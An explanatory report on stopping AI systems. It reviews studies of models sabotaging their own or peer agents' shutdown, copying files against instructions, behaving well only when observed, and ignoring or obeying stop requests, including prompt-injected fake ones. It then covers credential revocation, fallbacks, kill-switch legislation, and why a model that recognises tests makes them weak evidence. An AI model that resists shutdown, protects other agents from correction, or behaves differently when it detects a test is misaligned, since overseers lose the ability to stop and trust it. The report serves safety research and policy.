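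The presence of another agent also changed how models behaved when they faced their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 1 percent of runs when it was alone and in 31 percent when it knew of a partner, so testing it only alone would have missed most of this behavior.

Pressure to finish the task can't easily explain these results, because the models sabotaged the task they were given. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal and that her team doesn't know why the models behaved this way. The paper's possible explanations include role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a genuine motive to preserve others. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) points out that the study defines the behaviour by its outcome and doesn't claim that the models have social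 feelings.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team also got different figures when it reran that model with the same set-up. The developer may have changed the model in the meantime. Rates measured on a model available only through its developer's service can therefore go out of date without anyone outside the company knowing why.

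The replication then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose his job after a bad review. Across four models, protection of the human didn't differ significantly from protection of the AI. This counts against the explanation that models protect other AIs out of loyalty to machines. It fits the idea that training to be considerate has taught models to shield anyone they regard as a colleague, even from a fair assessment, as people sometimes do when they inflate references.

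Misunderstanding doesn't explain the behaviour well either. According to an automatic classifier, Kimi K2.5 recognised the conflict and justified the breach in its written reasoning in 99 percent of the cases where it copied files against its instructions. More reasoning reduced protective behaviour in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 but increased it in Gemini 3 Flash.

In September 2026, Amelie Knecht and three colleagues published *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a larger comparison that tested 17 models for interference with another agent's shutdown. According to the newspaper Financial Express, models interfered in 38.3 percent of runs with several agents and 8.4 percent of control runs. Interference was more common when there were more agents and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. Instructing models not to interfere reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

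The argument from goals predicts the effect of reversibility, since an agent loses more from a permanent stop than from a pause. But a model that had only learned not to harm colleagues would show the same effect, because deletion looks like a greater harm than interruption. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests an easy precaution: operators could pause an agent and keep its files instead of deleting it, which would give it and any agents around it less reason to object. Financial Express stresses that these results came from controlled environments and don't show that a model could defeat a well-designed shutdown mechanism.

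### Stop requests during ordinary work

Most of these tests use invented scenarios, which a model may recognise as tests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what happens when somebody interrupts routine work. They took recordings of agents doing programming tasks, inserted a stop request at one of ten points, and asked a model to continue from there. The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Testing seven models with six kinds of request at all ten points in each recording gave 63,000 tests.

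A request to stop may be a prompt injection, text that an outsider has planted in something the agent reads. The agent could therefore ask the surrounding software to check the request's digital signature, a code that only the authorised operator could have produced. With this check available, agents failed to comply with the request in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 percent of tests on each benchmark.

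Biyani and colleagues also ran each model 300 times on each of the two benchmarks without any means of checking. Non-compliance across both benchmarks rose to about 12 percent, from about 2 percent with the check. In a smaller test, they planted a false stop request in data that the agent read during its task. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Ignored a real request, check available | Ignored a real request, no check | Obeyed a planted request |
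|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of real shutdown requests but obeyed only one planted request in 32, so it seems to have distrusted unsigned messages in general. With the check, it obeyed every real request. Gemini 3.1 Pro was too ready to obey, and anyone who could write in a file it read could probably have stopped it. Some of what looks like shutdown resistance is reasonable suspicion, which engineers can address with a well-understood security technique.

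The check didn't prevent every failure. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the failures came after the agent had received confirmation that the request was genuine. In 18.5 percent of all SWE-chat failures, the agent agreed to stop but mistakenly chose the option to postpone. In about a quarter, it said the task came first. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that told it to stop immediately as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

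Failure rates also depended on where in the recording the request appeared, but the direction of the effect varied. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6 percent near the start to 6.1 percent near the end, when more agents wrote that they had almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's fell from 21.6 percent to 2.9 percent, mainly because it treated late requests as less suspicious. Testing interruptions only at the start of a job would have given misleading results for both models.

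Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely it was that each transcript came from a test. The average estimate for SWE-chat was 0.79 after the request to stop, close to the 0.81 the models gave transcripts of real use. The benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. The tests based on real conversations are therefore harder to recognise as tests, and they still produced some failures.

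Biyani and colleagues acknowledge two important gaps in the method. It inserts the request whatever the agent does, so an agent that would have persuaded its operator never to ask would get a perfect score. And it tests only goals that people gave the agent in the prompt. A model that had acquired a different goal in training might resist more. The software also blocked the agents' commands, so an agent that decided to stop only wrote a reply and didn't end any running program.

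### What debugging would and wouldn't fix

Misunderstanding is the explanation with the strongest evidence, and ordinary product work can prevent most of these misunderstandings. Developers can say which instruction takes priority, explain what the agent must do to comply, and sign the request. Each of these measures reduced failures in at least one experiment. Developers also need to retest the wording with every new model, since Grok 4 still resisted in most runs when given the instruction that worked on GPT-5.

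Pressure to finish the task is also a well-supported explanation, at least when the model's own shutdown is at stake. Gemini often tried to save its results before the shutdown, and it always complied when the shutdown came after it had submitted them. Good wording suppresses this pressure, but engineers could also weaken its cause by saving an agent's progress automatically, so that the agent has less to lose by stopping. In the earlier inequality, this lowers *V*, the value at stake, instead of raising *c*, the cost of interfering. It won't help in an emergency in which the work itself is doing the damage, because then the operator wants the agent to abandon the work.

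Developers could change the pressure itself by changing what training rewards. Thorstad suggests including more shutdown requests in training, and much of this work would look like normal product improvement. But one result from the peer-preservation replication suggests that developers could misjudge their success if they track only one kind of misbehaviour. The replication tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, after each of three stages of training. The combined rate of four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percent. Over the same stages, copying files fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5 percent. The result comes from a single small model, and larger ones may differ.

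Role-play probably accounts for part of the blackmail and most of the biased advice about replacements. More realistic tests would show how much of this behavior persists outside a story. If it does persist, it could do harm even as role-play, because an agent playing a threatened machine can send a real threat if it has access to real email. Developers can reduce the opportunity by using permissions to keep agents away from decisions about their own future or that of their partners, which ordinary engineering handles well.

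No experiment so far has separated a preference for survival from the other explanations. Instructions and task pressure explain models' protection of other models least well, but models treat human colleagues similarly, which points to a misplaced concern for others. If a model did value its own operation, better instructions would be a poor remedy, because it could follow them in every test like these and still work to prevent a shutdown request that it saw coming. ShutdownMod can't detect that behaviour. Finding out whether a model would behave this way would require either tests in which the agent can influence whether people stop it but doesn't know it is being tested, or a way to read a model's goals from its internal workings.

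## Whether an AI system can be stopped, and what it falls back to

An agent that never resists shutdown can still do damage after someone tells it to stop. The command may reach only one of several copies, or arrive after the agent has sent a payment, and sometimes stopping the agent itself hurts people.

### A stop command and a payment agent

One example is the agent that pays a company's invoices. The company rents the model from a developer, and the model runs in the developer's data centres. The harness, which connects the model to its tools, runs on the company's computers. It shows the model each invoice, receives a decision and sends a payment instruction to the bank. The bank accepts the instruction because it comes with a credential, a secret code showing that the company has authorised the harness to pay. A second copy of the agent pays overseas suppliers from a rented server.

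One afternoon, a clerk notices that the agent has been paying a fraudulent supplier. Of the supplier's 40 invoices, the bank has already paid 25 and is holding ten for its overnight run, and the agent hasn't yet sent the last five. The clerk halts the harness, which prevents the last five payments but doesn't affect the other 35 or stop the copy on the rented server. The bank will cancel the ten it is holding only if somebody asks before the overnight run, and the company will have to try to recover the money for the 25 already paid.

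| Kind of stop | What it stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent to stop | That agent, if it complies | Other copies, and programs the agent has started |
| Halting the harness | The agent's decisions and actions on that computer | Other copies, scheduled jobs, payments already sent |
| Revoking the credential | New payments by every copy that uses it | Anything that doesn't need that credential |
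| Freezing the bank account | All further payments from the account, including those the bank is holding | The agent itself, which can still send emails or change records |
| Ending the company's access to the model | All the company's agents that rely on the model | Ordinary programs, and any harness that switches to another model |
| Shutting the model down for everyone | Every agent that relies on the developer's service | The same, while unrelated customers lose the service |

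Halting the harness may not last. Companies often set important programs to restart automatically after a crash, and unless someone also registers the stop with the restart software, it may handle the halt as a crash and restart the harness.

Revoking the credential is usually better, because it works on every copy of the agent that uses the credential, wherever the copy runs. But it may not work immediately, because the bank can accept some temporary credentials by checking a signature, without checking whether the company has revoked them. These remain usable until they expire. If the agent pays out *r* dollars a minute, people take *d* minutes to decide to stop it and the stop takes *t* minutes to work, the company loses up to *r*(*d* + *t*) after the first alarm. At $2,000 a minute, with half an hour to decide and a credential that lasts another 15 minutes after that, the company loses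 up to $90,000. If the credential lasts another 24 hours instead, it loses up to $2.94 million.

Half an hour is a realistic estimate of how long the decision takes, since OpenAI gives its staff that long to check a severe alert. Goryachev reports in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (2026) that OpenAI told members of Congress in September it was still building a fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. An autonomous shutdown would remove most of the delay, but false alarms would also trigger it, so the company would need to be able to tolerate unnecessary stops.

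An agent with enough access can also create credentials of its own, as OpenAI's agents did, and people may not think to revoke them.

Engineers can avoid some of this by having the company issue a permit that expires every ten minutes and renew it only while all is well. The bank rejects any payment without a current permit, so the company doesn't have to send a stop command to every copy. Within ten minutes, a copy that everyone has forgotten can no longer make payments, much as a watchdog timer stops a robot arm when the heartbeat fails. The permit has to come from a computer the agent cannot control, or the agent could renew it itself.

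### The British advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. The NCSC wants organisations to limit what agents can reach, monitor them, and keep the ability to shut them down immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). CIR Magazine's *NCSC* connects the advice with the AI Security Institute's July tests.

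Much of the advice would make a stop more effective. SC Media UK reports that the NCSC recommends giving every agent its own identity and limited, short-lived credentials. If the two payment agents have separate identities, the company can cut off one without disturbing the other and can tell from its logs which one made each payment. Short-lived credentials reduce *t*. The NCSC also recommends blocking all network connections except those on an approved list, which would make it harder for an agent to start a copy elsewhere.

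In guidance quoted by DIGIT, the NCSC warns organisations using AI agents, "do not rely on prompting alone". An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so on a long task the harness may compress the earlier text and lose a rule about stopping. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions and backing them with technical controls. This is another reason for caution about the shutdown experiments in which one clear sentence produced full compliance, because those tasks were short.

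The advice is sound but not binding, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. An organisation also can't tell whether it can stop an agent immediately until it has traced everything the agent can start. Acora's *Is your business prepared to shut down an AI agent*, a supplier's article, describes shutdown as a coordinated process rather than a single button.

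### Hosted models and public weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control, and customers send requests to those computers. The developer can refuse requests from one customer or from everybody. It still has to find every place where the model is running, and in July OpenAI at first missed one.

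Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer can remove the file from its website and stop its own service, but it can't stop a copy on somebody else's computer. Each person running a copy has a separate off-switch, and some may not want to use it. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to ignore requests to stop. The same problem arises if someone steals a hosted model's weights.

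Public weights have an advantage when stopping a model would be harmful. A hospital that relies on a hosted model loses it if the developer shuts the service down, perhaps because of an incident unrelated to hospitals. If the hospital keeps a public model on its own machines, nobody outside can take it away. Central control makes a dangerous model easier to stop, but one shutdown can also disrupt thousands of organisations at once.

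### Cutting the power

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, conclude that if nobody can stop an AI system's software, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. They consider a power cut most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. In that case, the company that owns the hardware can turn the machines off itself if it cooperates, and if it refuses, the realistic route is a court order. They regard cutting power from the grid as at best a weak backstop.

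They identify five ways such an order could fail. Officials might not be able to locate the machines, and several legal and institutional questions remain unsettled. Cutting the grid connection also may not turn off a data centre, because its owners install backup power to keep it running. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. An order to cut power as an emergency stop would therefore need to cover the backup supply too.

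A system that had spread around the world would be much harder to stop. Vermeer examined three possible responses for RAND, a US research organisation. The United States could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, try to shut down the whole internet, or deploy specialised AI tools against the rogue system. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarises the findings as showing that none of these is reliable and that they could do catastrophic damage of their own.

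An electromagnetic pulse would disable a hospital's servers as well as a rogue AI's. Disconnecting the internet would prevent copies of the AI from communicating but wouldn't turn off the computers they run on. A specialised AI built to fight the rogue system would have to be good enough to beat it and still remain under control, so the original problem of controlling a powerful AI would remain.

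Vermeer calls the work a preliminary exploration and limits it to measures with global reach that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice. It is therefore mainly evidence that people need to stop a dangerous system before it spreads, while local measures still work. It has little bearing on an invoice agent that runs on two servers. AI companies are building ways to stop their systems in an emergency, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

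### When the fallback does the harm

Even a stop that reaches everything can leave a task in a dangerous state. For example, an AI agent might be stopped after it pays a supplier but before it records the payment, so whoever takes over pays again. Engineers can prevent this by giving each invoice a unique reference and having the bank reject any payment whose reference it has seen before. But they have to build this in before an emergency, and the right precaution differs from one job to the next.

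For a driverless car, the usual fallback is to pull over and stop. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, moving about 20 feet at 7 miles per hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits later that month.

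In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the accident as a side collision. The software then moved the car out of traffic, as it was designed to do after such a collision. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here the car pulled over based on a wrong assessment of what had happened. A simple fallback controller doesn't help if the system that decides when to use it has assessed the situation incorrectly. The Simplex architecture also depends on its monitor having accurate information about the machine's state.

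Staying put after every collision wouldn't always be safe either. A car that stops on a railway crossing needs to move, and San Francisco's fire department had complained that year about driverless cars blocking its crews. But engineers could require the car to stay still after any impact until a sensor or a person confirms that nobody is underneath. In Leveson's hazard analysis, the accident resulted from a command given in the wrong circumstances, and analysts can look for such commands before anyone is hurt.

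The agent that moves a hospital's records to a new database could fail in a similar way if its fallback is to restore the old one. If doctors have already entered test results in the new database, restoring the old one will lose those results. Freezing both databases would protect the records but leave the doctors without them, so the hospital might keep a read-only copy for staff. Somebody who knows how the hospital works has to choose between these designs, because the choice can't be built into a general-purpose off-switch.

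### A fallback that can do the job

A fallback controller has to be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly and capable enough to do the essential work. Suppose the company with the payment agent receives 600 invoices a day. Its fallback is an ordinary program that pays an invoice only if it comes from a known supplier and matches an order, and 450 of the invoices meet those conditions. Two clerks, who can each check 75 a day, handle the rest, so the company can leave the agent off for as long as it likes.

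Without the program, the clerks would fall behind by 450 invoices a day, or 2,250 in a working week. Suppliers would complain, and managers would want to restart the agent before anyone had found the fault. A good fallback therefore also makes people more willing to use the off-switch, and to use it early, when they only suspect a fault. But the company has to maintain the fallback. If it dismisses the clerks, or never practises running without the agent, it may find out during an emergency that it can no longer do so.

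An earlier version of the same model would be quicker to set up as a fallback than a rule-based program, and it would handle more of the work. But it may share a fault with the current version, especially if the fault came from training data or a scoring rule used for both. The rule-based program is less likely to have the same fault.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests a more basic precaution. For repetitive tasks, organisations should consider other solutions that may carry less risk than an agent, and ask whether they need the task at all. If a simple program can safely pay three-quarters of the invoices, the company could always use it for those invoices.

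Some work has no simpler controller to fall back to. Nobody can write a short, verified program that does legal research, but switching off a research agent usually only delays the work. Switching off an AI system is dangerous when its job cannot safely wait and nothing simpler can do it. A system that defends a company's network against attacks too fast for people to follow might be an example, because turning it off would leave the network unprotected.

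As AI systems improve, the gap between what they do and what a simple fallback can do will grow, and organisations may come to depend on work the fallback can't do. Engineers can slow this down by refusing to put a system in charge of essential work until a fallback exists, as aircraft designers do. But competitors who skip that step will save money until something goes wrong, which is one argument for requiring fallbacks by law.

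### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest requirement of this kind. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in machinery. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing these systems must be able to interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. Article 15 requires the systems to be robust and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this.

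Article 14 thus requires a safe state as well as a stop button, as the Cruise accident suggests a law should. But it covers only high-risk systems, and that classification depends on what a system is for. A company's invoice agent or a coding agent inside an AI laboratory would not normally count. Providers of high-risk systems must also show that the systems comply before selling them, though for many uses they may do the assessment themselves. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

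| Measure | What it asks for | Proof that the stop works | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | A way to halt high-risk systems in a safe state; robustness, possibly through backups | Assessment before sale, often by the provider itself | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to cut off users and shut models down; federal power to order it | Federal check after an ordered shutdown | Bill in the US House of Representatives |
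| California's order of 18 September 2026 | A study of whether to require an off-switch | None | Complete; agencies reported in November |
| California's November recommendations | Shutdown plans; state power to order a shutdown | Developers would have to demonstrate the ability | Not law; the governor's staff have drafted legislation |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off individual users, and shut the system down.

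The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after deciding that a serious incident had occurred. Serious incidents include sabotage of a shutdown, unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a system hiding its actions from a monitor. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

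The bill would require Homeland Security to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Because it would only have to consider these things, the bill doesn't guarantee that any customer will have a working fallback.

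The bill also does not require a company to test its off-switch in advance. The government would check compliance only after a company confirmed that it had carried out an order. A technical defect is excused if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages companies to look for faults and repair them, but as the bill is worded, a company that never tests its switch could discover a defect during an emergency and still escape a penalty.

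The emergency power might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, although lawmakers cited that attack in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer part of a test, but a clearer definition would settle this. Downloadable models are another gap, because a company that publishes weights may not meet the bill's conditions on revenue and access. Even a company that met them could shut down only the copies it ran.

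The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory off-switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order did not require anyone to install a switch, but the agencies recommended going ahead with a mandatory one.

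The recommendations would require developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Of these measures, this one most directly requires proof that the switch works. How much it achieves will depend on what developers have to demonstrate. A developer that stops one model on one computer cluster, on a day it chose, proves much less than one that stops everything at short notice while inspectors look for copies still running.

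The state could also order a shutdown itself if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. After every order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance, as safety engineers do after accidents.

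Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the power would apply when a developer "cannot or will not" contain a dangerous system. An order is a good remedy for a developer that will not act, but it achieves nothing if the developer cannot, and the state would then have to turn to whoever owns the computers or supplies their electricity. Colgan and colleagues had made a similar criticism in October of earlier proposals, which they said dealt with who should decide to stop a system but not with how to carry out the decision.

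In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. The legislature was due to return on 7 December. Until it acts, California has no power to order such a shutdown.

### Why some people oppose these laws

In September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and urged American companies to keep advancing to stay ahead of China, according to The Korea Times. That is an argument against slowing development, and it has less force against an off-switch that a company tests occasionally and hopes never to use.

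TechRepublic notes that a government order to slow or shut down a model could interrupt the work of every company that uses it. This risk is a reason to require fallbacks alongside off-switches, and to try narrow measures first, such as suspending one account. It is a weaker argument against having an off-switch at all, because a developer may have to shut its model down whether or not the law provides for it.

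Supporters of public weights have feared that a shutdown duty would make it impossible to publish models this way. The issue came up in California in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else might switch off. The final version limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, which largely answers Li's objection but leaves downloaded copies without a central switch.

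Newsom vetoed SB 1047 (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public "a false sense of security". The same objection applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which also uses a cost threshold. A small model that controls a chemical plant may need an off-switch more than a large one that writes advertisements.

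An off-switch that outsiders can operate is also a new target. Someone who stole its credentials could shut down thousands of customers' systems at once, and an official could misuse it for political reasons. Requiring signed commands with two people's approval would make stolen credentials less useful, and court review offers some protection against misuse by officials. Both take time, which people may not have when a system is doing damage, so lawmakers will have to decide how much delay to accept in exchange for protection against a wrongful shutdown.

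## What evidence would show whether more research is needed

Pinker and LeCun expect AI to become safe the way aircraft did, with engineers studying each failure and fixing its cause. That works only if people can recover from the accidents. If they can't, they have to rely on tests and arguments made in advance, and a long run of tests without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

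### Learning from accidents

Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, according to Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He adds that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. At a steady rate, the risk would have halved about every seven and a half years. Other technologies also became safer through experience. The first cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation damage, according to The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*. Engineers found and removed the causes only after people had died or lost limbs.

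Several conditions helped the aviation industry learn this way. A crash could kill everyone on board, but everyone else could still investigate it and change the next aircraft. Airliners of one type flew for decades, which gave investigators time to find a fault and engineers time to correct it across the fleet. Investigators recovered flight recorders and published their findings, so other airlines could learn from one airline's crash.

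AI failures have been survivable so far. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. It presents this as support for iterative deployment, or releasing a system in stages and learning from each one. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day its staff linked other agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

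The time between designs is much shorter in AI than in aviation. OpenAI had a candidate to succeed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, less than a month after Astra's release. It cancelled the candidate's release because the new model was less honest about its actions and more inclined to exceed what users had authorised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the decision but thought the release cycle had become too fast. The cancellation shows that a company can slow down when its tests look bad, but a company that replaces its models every few weeks has little time to learn how each one fails.

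AI companies share only part of their investigations. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published accounts of their 2026 incidents, but each largely decided what outsiders could see. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Such a body could spread lessons between companies, as air-crash investigators do, but those investigators usually also have a legal right to the evidence.

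Barak also points out that an airline can count safe landings, but no single number covers all the ways a general-purpose AI system can do harm. He still thinks developers can learn a lot from today's models, because he expects more powerful ones to be largely scaled-up versions of them. For the same reason, he doubts that a safety method will work on future systems if it shows no sign of working now.

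The case for iteration is weaker for faults that an agent finds by searching, because the agent can look for another weak point after each fix. Metal fatigue doesn't adapt this way when engineers strengthen a wing. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet by a new route a day after the company resumed its tests. The number of gaps engineers have closed is therefore weak evidence of how many remain, and the rate at which agents find new ones is more informative.

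Iteration also fails if the first serious accident leaves nobody able to correct the system. AISI has argued that models lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of human control, so developers could rely on tests showing this. They would need a different kind of evidence for much more capable models. Smaller accidents beforehand would help developers prevent a serious one only if both had the same causes. An agent that behaved well until it could escape correction would produce no such small accidents. The agents of 2026 were not so careful, since many wrote down what they were doing. That is some evidence that warnings will come before a serious accident, although it includes only the cases people noticed.

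OpenAI now accepts part of this argument. On 30 November it proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The drug industry made a similar change in the twentieth century, when companies began testing drugs before selling them. How much protection OpenAI's proposal would give depends on what the tests can show.

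### What a clean test record can show

Suppose an agent prevents its shutdown with probability *p* on each occasion, independently of the others. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is high, a long run of passes is unlikely, so a developer who sees one can rule out high values of *p*. To rule them out with 95 percent confidence, the developer solves

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05,

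which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate they still allow |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

An off-switch that works in a thousand tests out of a thousand could still have a failure rate of about 0.3 percent. At that rate, if a company tries to stop 10,000 agents a day, about 30 of them won't stop.

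Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing could not establish the reliability required of the most critical software. The usual target for airliners is no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Three billion hours of testing on one computer would take more than 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that a program that has run for a certain time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure, if nothing else is known about it.

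Aircraft makers get round the limit by using other evidence as well. They keep critical parts simple enough to analyse and add backups of a different design. The Simplex architecture also uses other evidence, in the form of a proof that covers every command the untrusted controller could give. An off-switch on separate hardware can be simple enough to analyse too, but engineers have no comparable way to analyse what a language model will do when someone tries to use the switch.

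The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Google DeepMind's 1,000 runs with one set of instructions put an upper limit on the failure rate for that model, task and wording, but they provide almost no evidence about an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer warns that a problem may be too rare to appear in tests but still occur once many people use the system. More tests of the same kind would reduce that risk, but the earlier results become much less useful when a new version of the model is released.

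### When a model recognises a test

Test results also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent recognises 95 percent of its tests and always allows shutdown in those. In the other 5 percent it behaves as it would in real use, where it resists 2 percent of the time. Its failure rate in testing is then

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. It has about a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a single failure. The developer would conclude that the true rate was below 0.3 percent, when it was really 2 percent.

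Only tests that the agent fails to recognise as tests count as evidence about real use. If the agent recognises a share *a* of the *n* tests, the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *a*)). For 1,000 tests and *a* = 0.95, that is 6 percent. If the agent recognises every test, the tests provide no bound, however many the developer runs.

Nobody has a reliable value for *a*. One of the latest measurements comes from the ShutdownMod experiment, which built tests from real coding conversations. Other models judged that these tests looked almost like real use. The agent under test may still have recognised them as tests, but even then it may not have changed its behaviour.

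Models also mistake real situations for tests, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when it took the real internet for a simulation. A model that takes more risks when it believes it is being tested can look worse in testing than it would be in ordinary use. It can also do real damage if it takes a real situation for a test.

OpenAI has suggested that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds above which a training run can't go ahead, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. It also wants to keep automatic graders from seeing a model's written reasoning. If graders punished a model for writing that it had noticed a test, the model might learn to stop writing this down but still notice tests. Even without that pressure, a model may recognise a test and not mention it, so written reasoning gives only a minimum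 for *a*.

Reading a model's internal workings would help if researchers could do it reliably. Barak suspects that those workings are too messy to be read reliably enough for safety, though he thinks reading them can show which of two training methods leads to more deception. He puts more weight on detecting bad behaviour while models are in use. Monitoring real work avoids the problem of models recognising tests, but it finds failures only after they have begun, so it suits harms that people can still stop or repair.

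### A safety case for an off-switch

No single kind of evidence is enough, so engineers in some industries combine several in a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie each case to the context in which people will use the system. A stop that is adequate for a training run may be dangerous in a hospital. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

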